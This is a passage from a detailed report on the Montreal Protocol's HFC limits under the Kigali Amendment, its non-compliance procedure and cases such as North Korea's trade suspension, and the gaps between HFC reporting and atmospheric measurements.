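| India | 2028–2030 | 2031 | 29.7 |

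The final dates for the later group are those the Gulf states had suggested. India accepted a freeze three years earlier than it had suggested and Iran one year earlier, while Pakistan got a later freeze than it and China had jointly suggested. The 2024 freeze for most developing countries fell between the African and European suggestion and Brazil's. For developed countries, the parties adopted the baseline years and first cut that the EU and its partners had already suggested. The Panel's estimates let governments see how each concession would affect the climate, but the negotiators set the dates.

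The pace of the early cuts was also a political choice. In March 2016 TEAP judged that developing countries could feasibly cut demand for HFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning by an average of 5 per cent a year after the freeze, if factories converted within six years. At that rate, a country that froze demand in 2024 would have cut it by about 25 per cent by 2029. The Amendment requires a 10 per cent cut by then, from a baseline that also includes the HCFC allowance. The Panel left its March judgement out of its September summary but kept the scenario figures it was based on.

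Negotiators also settled most of the funding terms themselves, starting with the Vienna solutions, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Third Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* includes as an annex. The Panel could estimate the cost of converting a factory, but governments had to decide whether donors should pay to convert the same factory twice.

Uncertainty about prices and availability helps explain the demand for regular technology reviews. Decision XXVIII/2 requires the Panel to review alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that, using the criteria from decision XXVI/9. The parties also asked for a separate review four or five years before 2028 to consider delaying the later group's freeze by two years if its cooling industries were growing quickly. These reviews allowed governments to accept limits that stretched into the 2040s without relying completely on the 2016 forecasts.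 A finding that alternatives have become cheap would also strengthen the case for a faster phase-down.

### Fewer reports and meetings from 2026

In November 2026 the parties decided to restructure the Medical and Chemicals committee. The methyl bromide and foams committees will only have to report every two years, unless the parties need something sooner. Some technical meetings will take place in person less often. The Ozone Secretariat lists these changes with other measures to use resources more efficiently.

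The case for fewer reports is strong for methyl bromide, because alternatives had replaced 99 per cent of its controlled uses by 2016, according to UNEP. It is weaker for foams, because many small factories in developing countries still have to give up HFCs and the range of affordable gases is still changing.

The Panel will present its progress report online, and in 2027 the parties will try a four-day meeting of the Open-ended Working Group instead of the usual five. A shorter meeting will save money but could leave less time to question the experts. In 2016 the task force revised its work twice after such meetings, and the revisions answered governments' objections to its definition of a hot country.

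## How the non-compliance procedure works

When a country exceeds a limit under the Montreal Protocol, the other parties ask it to explain and then to produce a plan for getting back within the limit. They have rarely gone further. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's trade rights, the first time they had done this to a member, after it exceeded its HCFC limits and left most of the Implementation Committee's questions unanswered.

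*The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reprints the 1992 text of the procedure, which has 16 short paragraphs and a list of possible responses.

### From a yearly report to a case

Every party must report its production, imports and exports of each controlled substance by 30 September of the following year. The Ozone Secretariat calculates consumption from these figures and compares it with the country's limit. By 31 October 2025, 194 of the 198 parties had reported for 2024, 170 of them on time, according to UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). The other four, Armenia, Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe, were in breach for not reporting. Reporting was much worse in 1995, when about half the parties had still not sent in their data for 1993.

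Governments report their own figures. The Secretariat queries numbers that look wrong, but the Committee can gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. By the end of 1995, no party had formally challenged another's data.

A case can start in three ways. In one, set out in paragraph 1 of the procedure, a party that doubts another's compliance writes to the Secretariat with supporting information. The Secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks, and the other party normally has three months to reply. No party had used this route by the end of 1995.

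Under paragraph 3, the Secretariat can ask a country for an explanation if it notices a possible breach while preparing its yearly report. If the country does not answer within three months, or the two sides can't resolve the matter, the Secretariat must inform the Committee and the Meeting of the Parties. The Secretariat never made such a formal request in the period Victor studied, but by 2025 these requests were routine. That year it found 16 parties that had apparently exceeded a limit without an allowed reason, and several of the cases that reached the Committee in the autumn began with its letters in July, most of them about HFCs.

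Under the third route, in paragraph 4, a government can report itself if it can't comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". Israel did this in 2025. It had consumed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, above its limit of 1.60 (both weighted by ozone-depleting potential). It said its defence and health services needed the gases during the armed conflict and had no feasible alternatives. The Committee gave it until 31 March 2026 to submit a plan.

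### Review, plan and decision

The Implementation Committee's ten members are governments, not individual experts, and in practice two come from each of five regions. They serve for two years and can serve one more consecutive term. The Committee normally meets twice a year, in private. In June 1995 it turned away the first environmental group that asked to attend, saying that an outsider might limit frank discussion of sensitive information. The Multilateral Fund's secretariat and four implementing agencies do attend. A country can join the discussion of its own case but cannot help write the recommendation, even if it sits on the Committee.

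The Committee's task is to find an "amicable solution" that respects the Protocol. It usually asks the country for a plan of action with a limit for each year, a date for returning to compliance and the policies needed to get there. The 1992 text does not mention such plans, which developed through the Committee's practice. Kazakhstan's plan has commitments up to 2030, and its 2024 consumption of 0.25 tonnes was within them. Libya's plan included a ban on buying air conditioners that contain HCFCs. After Libya reported on the ban in 2025, the parties decided that the case needed no further action.

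The Committee can only recommend, so it sends draft decisions to the Meeting of the Parties. Under the 1992 text, governments should have the Committee's report six weeks before they meet. In 2025 the Committee finished on 1 November, two days before the parties met. Countries have until 30 September to report, which leaves the Committee little time to examine a new case. A member raised this problem but offered no solution. The parties still adopted all nine of the Committee's draft decisions that year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). They also rarely departed from its advice in the early years.

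### Three kinds of response

The procedure includes an "indicative list" of measures the parties can take. Item A is assistance, which includes money, training, technology and help collecting data. Item B is a caution, a formal warning in a decision of the parties. Item C is the suspension of specific rights under the treaty, with or without a time limit. These include rights to trade, to produce or consume controlled substances, and to receive money from the Fund.

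For developing countries, much of the assistance comes from the Fund. It pays for national ozone offices and data collection projects, and its agencies can report to the Committee on their progress. In 2025, for example, a Committee member asked about a national survey in Libya. UNIDO explained that it had hired an Egyptian firm to do the work with the Fund's money and was helping the firm get visas.

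The Fund can also withhold money. In 1994 the parties decided that developing countries would lose funding if they failed to report their baseline data within a year of the Fund approving their national programme and a project to strengthen their ozone office. Mauritania still did not report, and in 1995 the Committee recommended that it lose its status as an Article 5 party, and with it access to the Fund. Mauritania sent the data within days, before the parties could adopt the decision.

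That rule covered only baseline data, not the yearly reports, which countries more often submitted late. The Fund now also checks a country's consumption before it pays the next instalment of a grant, but its link with the Committee is still loose. Victor found that the Fund and its agencies had never referred a breach to the Committee. In 2025 a Committee member observed that problems often appeared first in countries' reports to the Fund or its agencies, and asked whether someone could alert the Committee earlier.

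### What the Committee did in its first five years

Victor studied the procedure for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute in Austria. He read the reports of the Committee's first 12 meetings, held between December 1990 and December 1995. He separated discussion of data reporting from discussion of everything else, which in practice meant the limits on chemicals, and general discussion from discussion of a particular country. He counted the lines in each category, and the table groups his counts into three periods.

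| Meetings | Lines counted | Data reporting | Other matters, particular countries | Other matters, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (December 1990 to August 1993) | 693 | 87% | 1% | 12% |
| 7–9 (November 1993 to October 1994) | 1,072 | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| 10–12 (August to December 1995) | 1,070 | 32% | 63% | 5% |

The Committee spent its first years trying to get missing reports, then turned to countries' difficulty meeting the limits as they took effect. Most of that later discussion concerned five countries that had reported themselves. The line counts behind these findings are only a rough measure of attention and don't measure results. Victor did the coding alone, and a single long debate about how to classify developing countries takes up much of the eighth report.

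Victor examined 16 invitations that the Committee sent in 1993 and 1994 to countries that had persistently failed to report baseline data, asking them to come and explain. The invitations went to 14 countries, two of which the Committee had to call back in the second year. In eight of the 16 cases the country brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting, and in four it did not cooperate at all. Victor concluded that the Committee had most influence when it dealt with a specific country that could comply fairly easily. He thought the Fund's grants for collecting data had done much more than the Committee to improve developing countries' reporting.

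The Committee had few tougher options because governments had not wanted it to have them. The parties adopted an interim procedure in 1990, and some, led by Norway, asked for a stronger one. A group of legal experts reworked the procedure but could agree on nothing tougher than the indicative list.

Part of the reason was that the treaty was strict. Many developing countries had joined to escape the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members, and the treaty did not let them opt out of individual provisions. They weren't sure they could meet the limits, so they did not want strict supervision. Patrick Széll, who chaired the legal experts, suggested that the stricter a treaty's obligations are, the weaker its supervision tends to be. Victor's account of the Protocol supports this, but Victor thought other treaties could avoid the problem by negotiating limits and supervision together.

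The United States proposed an elaborate procedure in 1987 but became less enthusiastic from 1990, when it was also negotiating over the Fund. It treated its payments to the Fund as voluntary and did not want a committee that could find it in breach for not paying. The Committee never discussed any country's contributions in the period Victor studied, although Italy and Portugal persistently failed to pay.

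Victor also warned against withholding the Fund's money as a penalty too often. Developing countries had joined partly for the money, and if enough of them lost it, they could go on making and using the chemicals outside the treaty. The penalty doesn't work against countries that receive nothing from the Fund.

### Russia asks for five more years

From 1 January 1996, developed countries had to give up almost all use of CFCs and two other chemicals. Russia had the same deadline because the Protocol did not class it as a developing country. In 1995 Russia asked for a five-year grace period for itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine.

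Russia intended the request for the Meeting of the Parties, where governments could have bargained over it. The request went instead to the Implementation Committee, which treated it as a self-report under paragraph 4 and split it into five cases. Poland and Bulgaria had some chance of complying in 1996. The Committee asked the other three for plans, took advice from the Panel's experts and found all three inadequate. It wanted more technical detail and a clearer political commitment.

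These countries could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, but the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, was willing to pay for their conversion. The Facility would not approve more projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine until the Committee and the parties had broadly approved those countries' plans. The parties also decided that a dispute over a country's reporting or actions could halt payments until the country settled it with the Committee. Russia had ignored repeated requests for its baseline figures, or even estimates of them, but soon reported them in full when the Committee refused to approve its plan without them.

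The Committee also wanted to stop some exports of ozone-depleting substances from all three countries. Belarus and Ukraine agreed. Russia, the former Soviet Union's only major CFC producer, hoped to earn hard currency from recycled chemicals and objected strongly. It argued that the parties should try the milder measures on the indicative list, such as financial assistance and cautions, before imposing trade sanctions. The final text banned the re-export of Russian chemicals through other former Soviet states but did not clearly ban direct sales to developing countries. The parties adopted it "by consensus", although Russia dissented.

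Victor's account ends in December 1995, so it covers Russia's data and draft plan but not whether its factories stopped making CFCs. Until then, the offer of money and the threat of delaying it had worked together. Russia would probably have had less reason to cooperate if the Committee had only criticised it, and it could have kept withholding its data if the money had come without conditions.

### North Korea loses its trade rights

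North Korea exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019. The next year it submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023, but said this would depend on technical and financial help from the Fund. The table compares its reported production and consumption in the years it missed its targets with the limits in the parties' 2025 decision. Figures are in tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential.

| Year | Production | Production limit | Consumption | Consumption limit |
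|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

The 2021 excess was trivial. In March 2024 two North Korean representatives told the Secretariat that it was a calculation error, which the country could have corrected by sending a request with an explanatory note. The country never sent one. It also did not explain the later figures in the way the Committee had asked, revise its plan or report on new policies. The parties cautioned it in 2020, 2023 and 2024 that continued breaches could lead to measures under item C.

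At the Committee's first meeting of 2025, a North Korean representative said that his country had partly banned HCFC imports and run awareness campaigns. He blamed the country's difficulties on having received none of the technology and financial cooperation that the Protocol promises. The Committee asked again for the missing information and warned that it would otherwise recommend suspension. By the autumn it had received nothing more, and several members felt that North Korea had already been asked and cautioned enough.

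On 7 November 2025 the parties suspended all rights to trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties. The suspension lasts until North Korea's own data show that it is back within its limits, or until the parties decide otherwise. It does not cover other controlled substances. Victor had predicted that the indicative list would never affect how countries behaved. The parties have now used the most severe measure on the list, but they don't yet know whether it will change North Korea's behaviour.

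A smaller breach can draw a harsher response. In 2024 North Korea's consumption was 1.4 per cent over its limit and its production 21 per cent over. Israel consumed 2.7 times its limit that year, but it reported the breach itself and promised a plan, and the Committee simply gave it more time. North Korea had been warned for years and had stopped replying.

Stopping trade could bring North Korea's consumption within its limit fairly quickly. The gap between its consumption and production in 2024 implies net imports of about 30 tonnes, or 58 per cent of consumption. Without those imports, and with production unchanged, consumption would fall to about 22 tonnes, well below the limit. Production would still be too high, because a trade ban doesn't restrict domestic production. The measure depends on exporting countries enforcing it and on smugglers not replacing the lost supply.

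### The dispute over a seat on the Committee

The same November meeting ended in an argument over who should sit on the Implementation Committee. The Eastern European group had not agreed on a nominee for one of its seats. It was also in dispute with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which have long taken part in the group. Three of the five complained that some members were trying to exclude them and stop them from making nominations. EU countries replied that the Montreal Protocol was the wrong place to settle the membership of regional groups.

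Czechia, which already sat on the Committee, nominated itself. Russia objected that the parties should elect only countries that their regional group had formally nominated. Czechia's supporters pointed out that Kazakhstan had nominated itself for the Fund's Executive Committee moments earlier and nobody had opposed it. Twenty-four countries, including the United States, Canada and much of Europe, spoke in favour of including Czechia. Kyrgyzstan backed Russia. After midnight the parties still had not settled the matter, and they agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting the following July, before the Committee next met.

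By July 2026 the seat had two nominations, and the head of the Ozone Secretariat warned that this might force the Protocol's first vote. During that week's talks in Bangkok, the parties instead approved the Committee's members by acclamation, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Neither side's arguments concerned a compliance case. But governments hold the seats, so a dispute between them can leave a seat empty, and the Committee relies on countries accepting its recommendations as fair. Government membership has also had advantages. Russia was a member in the mid-1990s, and Victor suspected that it might otherwise never have discussed its difficulties with the Committee.

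### Help or the threat of losing it

Many accounts of the procedure stress cooperation, and much of the evidence supports them. By 1995 every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline data. Until then, governments had themselves reported every problem with meeting the limits on chemicals, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected punishment. Kazakhstan and Libya kept to their plans without the parties resorting to suspension.

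Victor nevertheless thought that the cooperative approach worked better because it had a "hard" edge. Mauritania and Russia both reported their data only when they stood to lose money. These are only two cases, and both governments were withholding data they could easily supply. The same threat might not persuade a government to close a factory. Any wider deterrent effect is very hard to measure, because a penalty that is never imposed may have deterred every violation or had no effect.

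In both cases the threat was to withhold help, so the two explanations overlap. The money helped these governments comply, and they risked losing it if they did not. North Korea said it was receiving no help, so the parties had little to take away except trade. It did not answer the Committee even after three cautions, and its reported consumption fell too slowly to meet its limits.

North Korea had made its plan conditional on the Fund's help from the start, so its complaint can't be dismissed as a later excuse. A shortage of money may explain why it didn't convert its factories on time, but not why it failed to send a letter correcting an error of 0.03 tonnes. North Korea must report its data for 2026, the first full year under the trade suspension, by 30 September 2027.

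## What HFCs changed for reporting and compliance

North Korea lost its trade rights over HCFCs, but most of the Implementation Committee's recent cases concern HFCs. The table shows the HFC cases in UNEP's report on the Committee's July 2026 meeting.

| Kind of case | Parties |
|---|---|
| No HFC data for one or more baseline years | Azerbaijan, Central African Republic, Mauritania, Nepal, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saudi Arabia |
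| No report of a licensing system by the deadline | Central African Republic, Djibouti, San Marino |
| Request to change baseline data | Armenia, Belize, Mali, Somalia, South Africa |
| Reported consumption above the limit | Cabo Verde, Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan, Zambia |

Most of these cases are about records. Even Zambia, which appeared to be 23 per cent over its limit, had only made a mistake in its data.

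### Counting many gases in one unit

In 2013, when developing countries had to freeze their HCFC use, they reported eight HCFCs, two of which made up more than 96 per cent of the total. In 2023 they reported 58 different HFCs and HFC blends, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025). Customs officers therefore have to know exactly what is in each cylinder, and someone has to convert the quantity into CO2-equivalent.

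Suppose two countries each import 100 tonnes of HFCs and neither makes nor exports any. Country A buys mostly HFC-32, while Country B buys mostly R-404A, a three-HFC blend common in commercial refrigeration.

| Gas | Warming value | Country A (tonnes) | Country B (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-32 | 675 | 80 | 0 |
| HFC-134a | 1,430 | 20 | 20 |
| R-404A | 3,922 | 0 | 80 |
| Total weight | | 100 | 100 |
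| Total in CO2-equivalent | | 82,600 | 342,360 |

Country B's total is more than four times country A's. If country B's customs officers recorded everything as HFC-134a, its total would be 143,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, less than half the true figure. If the government reported the R-404A once as a blend and again as its three ingredients, the total would be 656,120 tonnes.

Zambia made the second kind of mistake. Its officials removed the duplicates and checked the new figures against import records from the revenue authority. The corrected data showed that the country was within its limit, and the Committee closed the case.

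Governments also report HFCs to the Ozone Secretariat and the Fund in slightly different forms, which makes the two sets of data hard to compare. The Fund's secretariat told the Committee that its online reporting system, which 127 countries now use, had reduced errors.

### Licences that came too late for the baseline

Under Article 4B of the Protocol, anyone who imports or exports a controlled gas needs a licence. The licences should give the government a record of what enters and leaves the country. The Kigali Amendment extended this requirement to HFCs. It let developing countries delay their licensing systems until 2021 (text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office), although the first baseline year for most of them was 2020.

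By 18 July 2026, 167 of the 173 parties that had ratified the Kigali Amendment had reported a licensing system for HFCs. Three of the other six had not yet reached their deadlines. Djibouti's draft decree had been waiting for approval since November 2025, and a presidential election delayed it further. San Marino was five years late and had not answered the Secretariat's letters about licensing, although it reports its data every year.

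A government only has to report that its licensing system exists, and nobody checks how well it works. The Environmental Investigation Agency took the following figures from the Secretariat's own review of 100 systems:

- 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, which the treaty makes compulsory.
- 29 issued a licence for each shipment.
- 25 were fully electronic and connected to customs clearance.
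- About a quarter covered goods in transit, including through free trade zones.

Some of these systems may do more than their written rules require. But if a licence covers a whole year's imports, a customs officer can't easily tell whether the importer has already used it up.

Late data causes similar problems. In 2024 only 163 parties reported by the 30 September deadline, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and seven still had not reported when the Committee met that autumn, though all seven had by July 2026. But a developing country that lacks HFC data for 2020–2022 may not be able to fill the gap by reporting late, because nobody kept the records.

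### How the Committee judged requests for a new baseline

A country can ask to correct its baseline data under rules from 2003, which were written for ozone-depleting gases. It must identify the years with incorrect figures, explain why they are incorrect and show why the new ones are right. The evidence can include licences, invoices, customs documents and surveys. The Committee reviews the request and the Meeting of the Parties decides.

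Six parties had such requests before the Committee in November 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By July 2026, Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco were within their limits under revised baselines. The Committee then considered five requests.

| Party | Change requested | Evidence | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | Baseline 67% lower | Import licences and invoices | Recommended for approval |
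| Armenia | Baseline 56% higher | Insufficient at five meetings | Wait for a verification report in 2027 |
| Mali | Baseline 273.5% higher | Survey and signed statements from importers | More documents needed |
| Somalia | 2022 consumption 172% higher | Customs documents not yet available | More documents needed |
| South Africa | Not discussed | Not discussed | Postponed at its request |

Belize had used the wrong unit conversions, which made its 2021 figure about ten times too high. The Secretariat checked the documents itself and got the same result as Belize. The correction cuts the country's allowance by two-thirds, so Belize had no obvious reason to make it up.

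Requests for a higher baseline need more caution. An inflated baseline would loosen a country's limits into the 2040s and could increase its claim on the Fund. A government that has just exceeded its limit has a clear motive to revise its old figures upward.

A country that says it lacked data for its HFC reports may be telling the truth. Mali had no money for a survey when it first reported, and its licensing system wasn't fully working in the baseline years. It said that conflict had made invoices and customs papers unavailable. It later did a survey with UNEP's support and estimated consumption in the industries the survey had missed. In Somalia, the intelligence agency monitors imports of chemicals and some gases, and security clearance had delayed the release of documents.

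The Committee gave both countries until 15 September to provide more evidence and offered to keep it confidential. It suggested that Mali obtain shipping or customs records from its trading partners. These records could fill gaps in Mali's own, because exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the HFCs and other controlled gases they reported exporting in 2024. The equivalent records for 2020–2022 may be less complete.

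Mali's limit for 2024 was 399,935 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and its reported consumption was 1,773,126 tonnes. The new baseline it requested would raise the limit to about 1.49 million tonnes, but Mali would still be 19 per cent over it.

Armenia chose another way to support its request. Its representative had acknowledged past gaps in import controls, poor data on blends and trouble monitoring online purchases. The Fund will pay for a check of Armenia's HFC consumption that includes the baseline years. Armenia can then keep or revise its request.

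### The first HFC limits

Of the 122 countries with the necessary data, 14 had reported HFC consumption above their baseline, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the ExCom97* (December 2025). One was Saint Lucia, whose case the parties had put off until its 2026 data were available because the pandemic had affected its baseline.

A few shipments can push a small country over its limit. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines used 45,975 tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2024 against a limit of 25,280. Five or six tonnes of R-404A would account for the excess. The country's first plan would not have brought it back within the limit until 2035, and in November 2025 the parties rejected the plan as too slow.

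By then the government had restricted imports so tightly, from January 2025, that consumption for the year fell to 17,599 tonnes. That was well within the limit, but there wasn't enough gas to service existing equipment. The government's revised plan allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, 42 per cent over the limit, and a return to the limit in 2027. The Committee sent a draft decision accepting this plan to the November meeting. The plan is probably easier to enforce than a quota that leaves hotels without working air conditioning and encourages smuggling.

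Cabo Verde consumed 2.8 times its limit in 2024 and had not answered two letters from the Secretariat. Tajikistan exceeded its limit by about 8 per cent in both 2023 and 2024 and did not send the plan the parties had requested. Its position is probably getting worse, because the slower HFC schedule, which it and a few other developed parties follow, lowered its limit from 95 to 65 per cent of its baseline in 2025.

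### Azerbaijan asks for the slower schedule

Azerbaijan ratified the Kigali Amendment in September 2025 and became bound by it on 22 February 2026. The Protocol classes it as a developed country, so the normal schedule limits its HFC consumption and production to 60 per cent of its baseline until the end of 2028. According to the Ozone Secretariat, in July 2026 it asked the parties to consider applying the slower schedule in paragraphs 2 and 4 of Article 2J.

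Under these paragraphs the limit would be 65 per cent until the end of 2028. The baseline would also include 25 per cent of Azerbaijan's old HCFC baseline instead of 15 per cent. Both schedules use the same percentages from 2029, but the larger baseline would raise those limits too.

Azerbaijan's draft decision would "confirm" that the slower schedule applies to it, which it presented as a question of how to apply the rules to a country that joined after the cuts had begun. But that schedule covers only the countries that the parties choose, and they made that choice in 2016, so Azerbaijan was asking for a new concession. Other late joiners might want the same. Azerbaijan also had not reported all its HFC data for the baseline years, so the parties could not calculate its limit under either schedule. Its member of the Committee left the room while the others discussed the missing data.

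### Gases that the reports missed

All these cases began with a government's report or its failure to report. The Committee may never notice a government that reports too little or doesn't know about a factory. The resulting errors can be large, as happened with two gases.

The Protocol had ended almost all production of CFC-11, a foam-blowing gas, by 2010. The gas breaks down slowly and at a known rate, so scientists can predict how quickly its concentration in the air should fall. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, found that the concentration was falling more slowly than predicted. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, after 2012.

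The Environmental Investigation Agency's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* describes how the group's investigation exposed illegal production in China, though some of the increase could in theory have come from old foam. The official production reports had neither revealed nor explained the problem, which was detected by air measurements and which investigators on the ground helped to explain.

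The Kigali Amendment's requirement to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, took effect in 2020. That year, a team led by Kieran Stanley estimated that the measures China and India reported should have cut global HFC-23 emissions by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. But air measurements showed emissions of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record. At a global warming potential of 14,800, that is 235 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, more than three times Brazil's HFC baseline.

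Those emissions came before the Kigali requirement took effect, so they don't prove that anyone broke it. The scientists thought either that the reported cuts had not been fully made or that some factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it. The gap persisted after 2020, and in 2024 the parties noted "with concern" that measured levels were still "substantially higher" than countries' reports implied, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/3*.

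Measurements are hard to turn into a compliance case. A station only detects gas in the air that reaches it, and large parts of the world have no suitable station nearby. Wind models usually trace the gas to a region rather than a factory. The Committee would then need a government to admit the problem or let it investigate.

### What the parties decided in Kigali

In November 2026 the parties adopted another decision on HFC-23. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged governments to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, along with any related analysis, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for further work. The parties had already requested updates from their experts in 2024 and 2025, so this is at least the third year in a row that they have responded to the gap by asking for more information. Better data could still narrow down the source, but sharing is voluntary,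 and the decision gives governments that want to hide emissions no reason to do it.

The parties could not agree on new monitoring stations. They discussed who would run and pay for the stations, how countries would share the data and who would be liable if something went wrong. The unsettled points included the arrangements for host countries. A host might also worry that its station would reveal emissions from its own factories first.

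At its 98th meeting, the Fund's Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to operate three other planned stations. It also chose the World Meteorological Organization as an implementing agency.

The talks on licensing and illegal trade grew out of the CFC-11 affair. In 2019 the Secretariat listed weaknesses in the Protocol's institutions, and governments have discussed them since 2020, including at a one-day informal meeting in Nairobi in November 2025. Two rival draft decisions then went to the meeting in Kigali, both in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

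The African countries mainly wanted practical help. Their draft asked the Secretariat to study ways of tracking gases, including in online shops, and to write standard procedures for detecting and seizing illegal shipments. It also asked for a checklist for licensing systems, a study of free licensing software for customs offices, and an assessment by the Fund of training needs.

A draft by Australia, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland put more of the work on governments. It asked countries to track gases through free trade zones, check companies' reports against customs data and report where their imports came from. Importing countries named the source for only 72 per cent of imports in 2024, which makes it hard to find shipments that one country recorded and the other did not. The draft also asked the Secretariat to tell all parties which of them had missed the yearly reporting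 deadline.

The drafts overlap, and a country could need both kinds of measure. A customs office needs a working database to do automatic checks, but new software won't help much unless someone is required to enter the source of each shipment. Even so, the parties could not agree on a decision, or on extra tools for countries to use voluntarily.

Nobody knows how much HFC smuggling there is. In 2022 the European industry estimated that illegal trade could make up as much as 30 per cent of its market, but legal suppliers lose sales to smugglers, so they benefit from a high figure. A 2019 survey of car repair shops by the German state of Hessen found that about 25 per cent of the HFC-134a they used was illegal. The survey is better evidence, though it covers one gas in one region. Smuggled gas doesn't appear in a country's consumption figures, so a government can report that it is within its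 limit while its workshops use much more. The parties will return to licensing and illegal trade in 2027.

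## How much the standing bodies sped agreement

Governments first discussed limits on HFCs in 2009 and adopted them in 2016. The Fund, the Panel and the compliance procedure operated throughout those years, so their existence alone can't explain why agreement came when it did. But they may explain why, once the main opponents agreed to negotiate, the parties took less than a year to write an amendment that all 197 could accept.

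### Seven years, nine years or eleven months

Most of the dates up to 2016 in this timeline come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016* (2016).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2009 | The parties' working group discusses the first proposal to control HFCs, from Mauritius and Micronesia |
| 2010 | Canada, Mexico and the United States bring a second proposal |
| 2011–2012 | Opponents prevent formal negotiations |
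| November 2014 | The parties agree to hold extra talks on HFCs in 2015 |
| April 2015 | India proposes its own amendment |
| 6 November 2015 | In Dubai, the parties agree to work towards an amendment in 2016 |
| 15 October 2016 | The parties adopt the Kigali Amendment |
| 1 January 2019 | The Amendment takes effect |
| November 2026 | 176 of the 198 parties have ratified |

The Ozone Secretariat counts seven years of negotiations, from the first proposal to adoption. Peixoto and colleagues refer to nine years of intense discussions, although they also date the first proposals to 2009. They may be counting from 2007, when, according to the Australian news site RenewEconomy, the Environmental Investigation Agency began campaigning on HFCs at the UN climate talks in Bali.

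Neither figure measures the time delegates spent negotiating. Early in the talks, in July 2009, delegates discussed HFCs at length in a contact group, a smaller session where governments work on a text, and left "upbeat", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–18 July 2009* (2009). Many parties then refused for years to discuss an amendment in any depth. The parties adopted the Amendment just over eleven months after the Dubai decision.

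### Who has ratified

The Amendment needed twenty ratifications to take effect and received the twentieth more than a year before January 2019. The largest economies took longer, with China and India ratifying in 2021 and the United States in 2022. The Amendment has averaged 17 to 18 ratifications a year since its adoption.

The 15 countries that got later or slower schedules in 2016, ten of them developing countries, have been slower to join than the rest. Five of the 15 (Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Uzbekistan) have not ratified, compared with 17 of the other 183 parties (about 9 per cent). Iran, Iraq and Qatar may see little urgency because their freeze starts only in 2028. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan would have to meet a limit of 65 per cent of their baseline as soon as they joined.

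The offer of money hasn't persuaded every country to join either. Eighteen of the 22 countries on allAfrica's list of non-members are developing countries, whose HFC work the Fund could support if they joined. Several, including Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen, have been through long civil wars, so their absence is probably weak evidence about the Amendment's terms.

### Six stalled years with the bodies in place

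For several years opponents mainly argued that HFCs belonged under another treaty. India, China, Argentina and others kept the HFC proposals out of a contact group at the 2011 meeting in Bali, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). In 2012 India, Cuba, China and Brazil objected that HFCs were outside the Protocol's scope. Micronesia answered that the Protocol's phase-out of HCFCs had caused the growth in HFCs, and that it would be "immoral" to pass the problem to the climate convention (IISD). Grants and technical reports could not settle a disagreement over which treaty should apply.

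Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–5 November 2015* (2015) describes how the Fund and the panels were also part of the dispute. Some developing countries felt misled because they had invested in HFCs to speed up the end of HCFCs, and other governments now wanted them to give up HFCs too. They complained that the Executive Committee had restricted their choice of technology, underpriced some projects and neglected small firms. Several questioned the expert panels' terms of reference, and even their science. Relying on an existing institution meant that negotiators also had to deal with its past, and much of the discussion in Dubai was about how the Fund had handled HCFCs.

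Governments' positions changed in 2015. India's proposal at the Bangkok meeting that April was its first sign of willingness to accept an HFC phase-down under the Protocol, according to the Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy foundation. Down To Earth's *Climate of change in Bangkok* reports that the parties also agreed there to study informally how to manage HFCs, and listed 18 issues to resolve. The 54 African countries backed an amendment the same year, according to IGSD (2016), which campaigned for one.

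Donors also changed their offer. Developing countries described their problems with the HCFC phase-out on the Monday of the Dubai meeting, and on the Tuesday developed countries offered concessions on several of them. A single developing country still held up the final decision for about fifteen hours. The treaty would have allowed the others to outvote it, but the parties have always preferred consensus.

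In these years, having a fund, a panel and a compliance procedure was not enough to produce an agreement. But they may have made a deal easier to write once governments wanted one, and the evidence for that comes from 2015 and 2016.

### What negotiators asked for

On 30 October 2015, delegates were still arguing over the terms on which a contact group could discuss HFCs, and most of the unsettled text was about finance, according to IISD Reporting Services (2015). The table compares some of the main demands with what the parties had agreed by the end of the Kigali meeting.

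| Demand | Body concerned | Answer by October 2016 | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for factories that had already converted once | Fund | Eligible on the same terms as first conversions | The price per kilogram |
| Freedom to choose industries and technologies | Fund | Written into the Committee's instructions | How the Committee would apply it |
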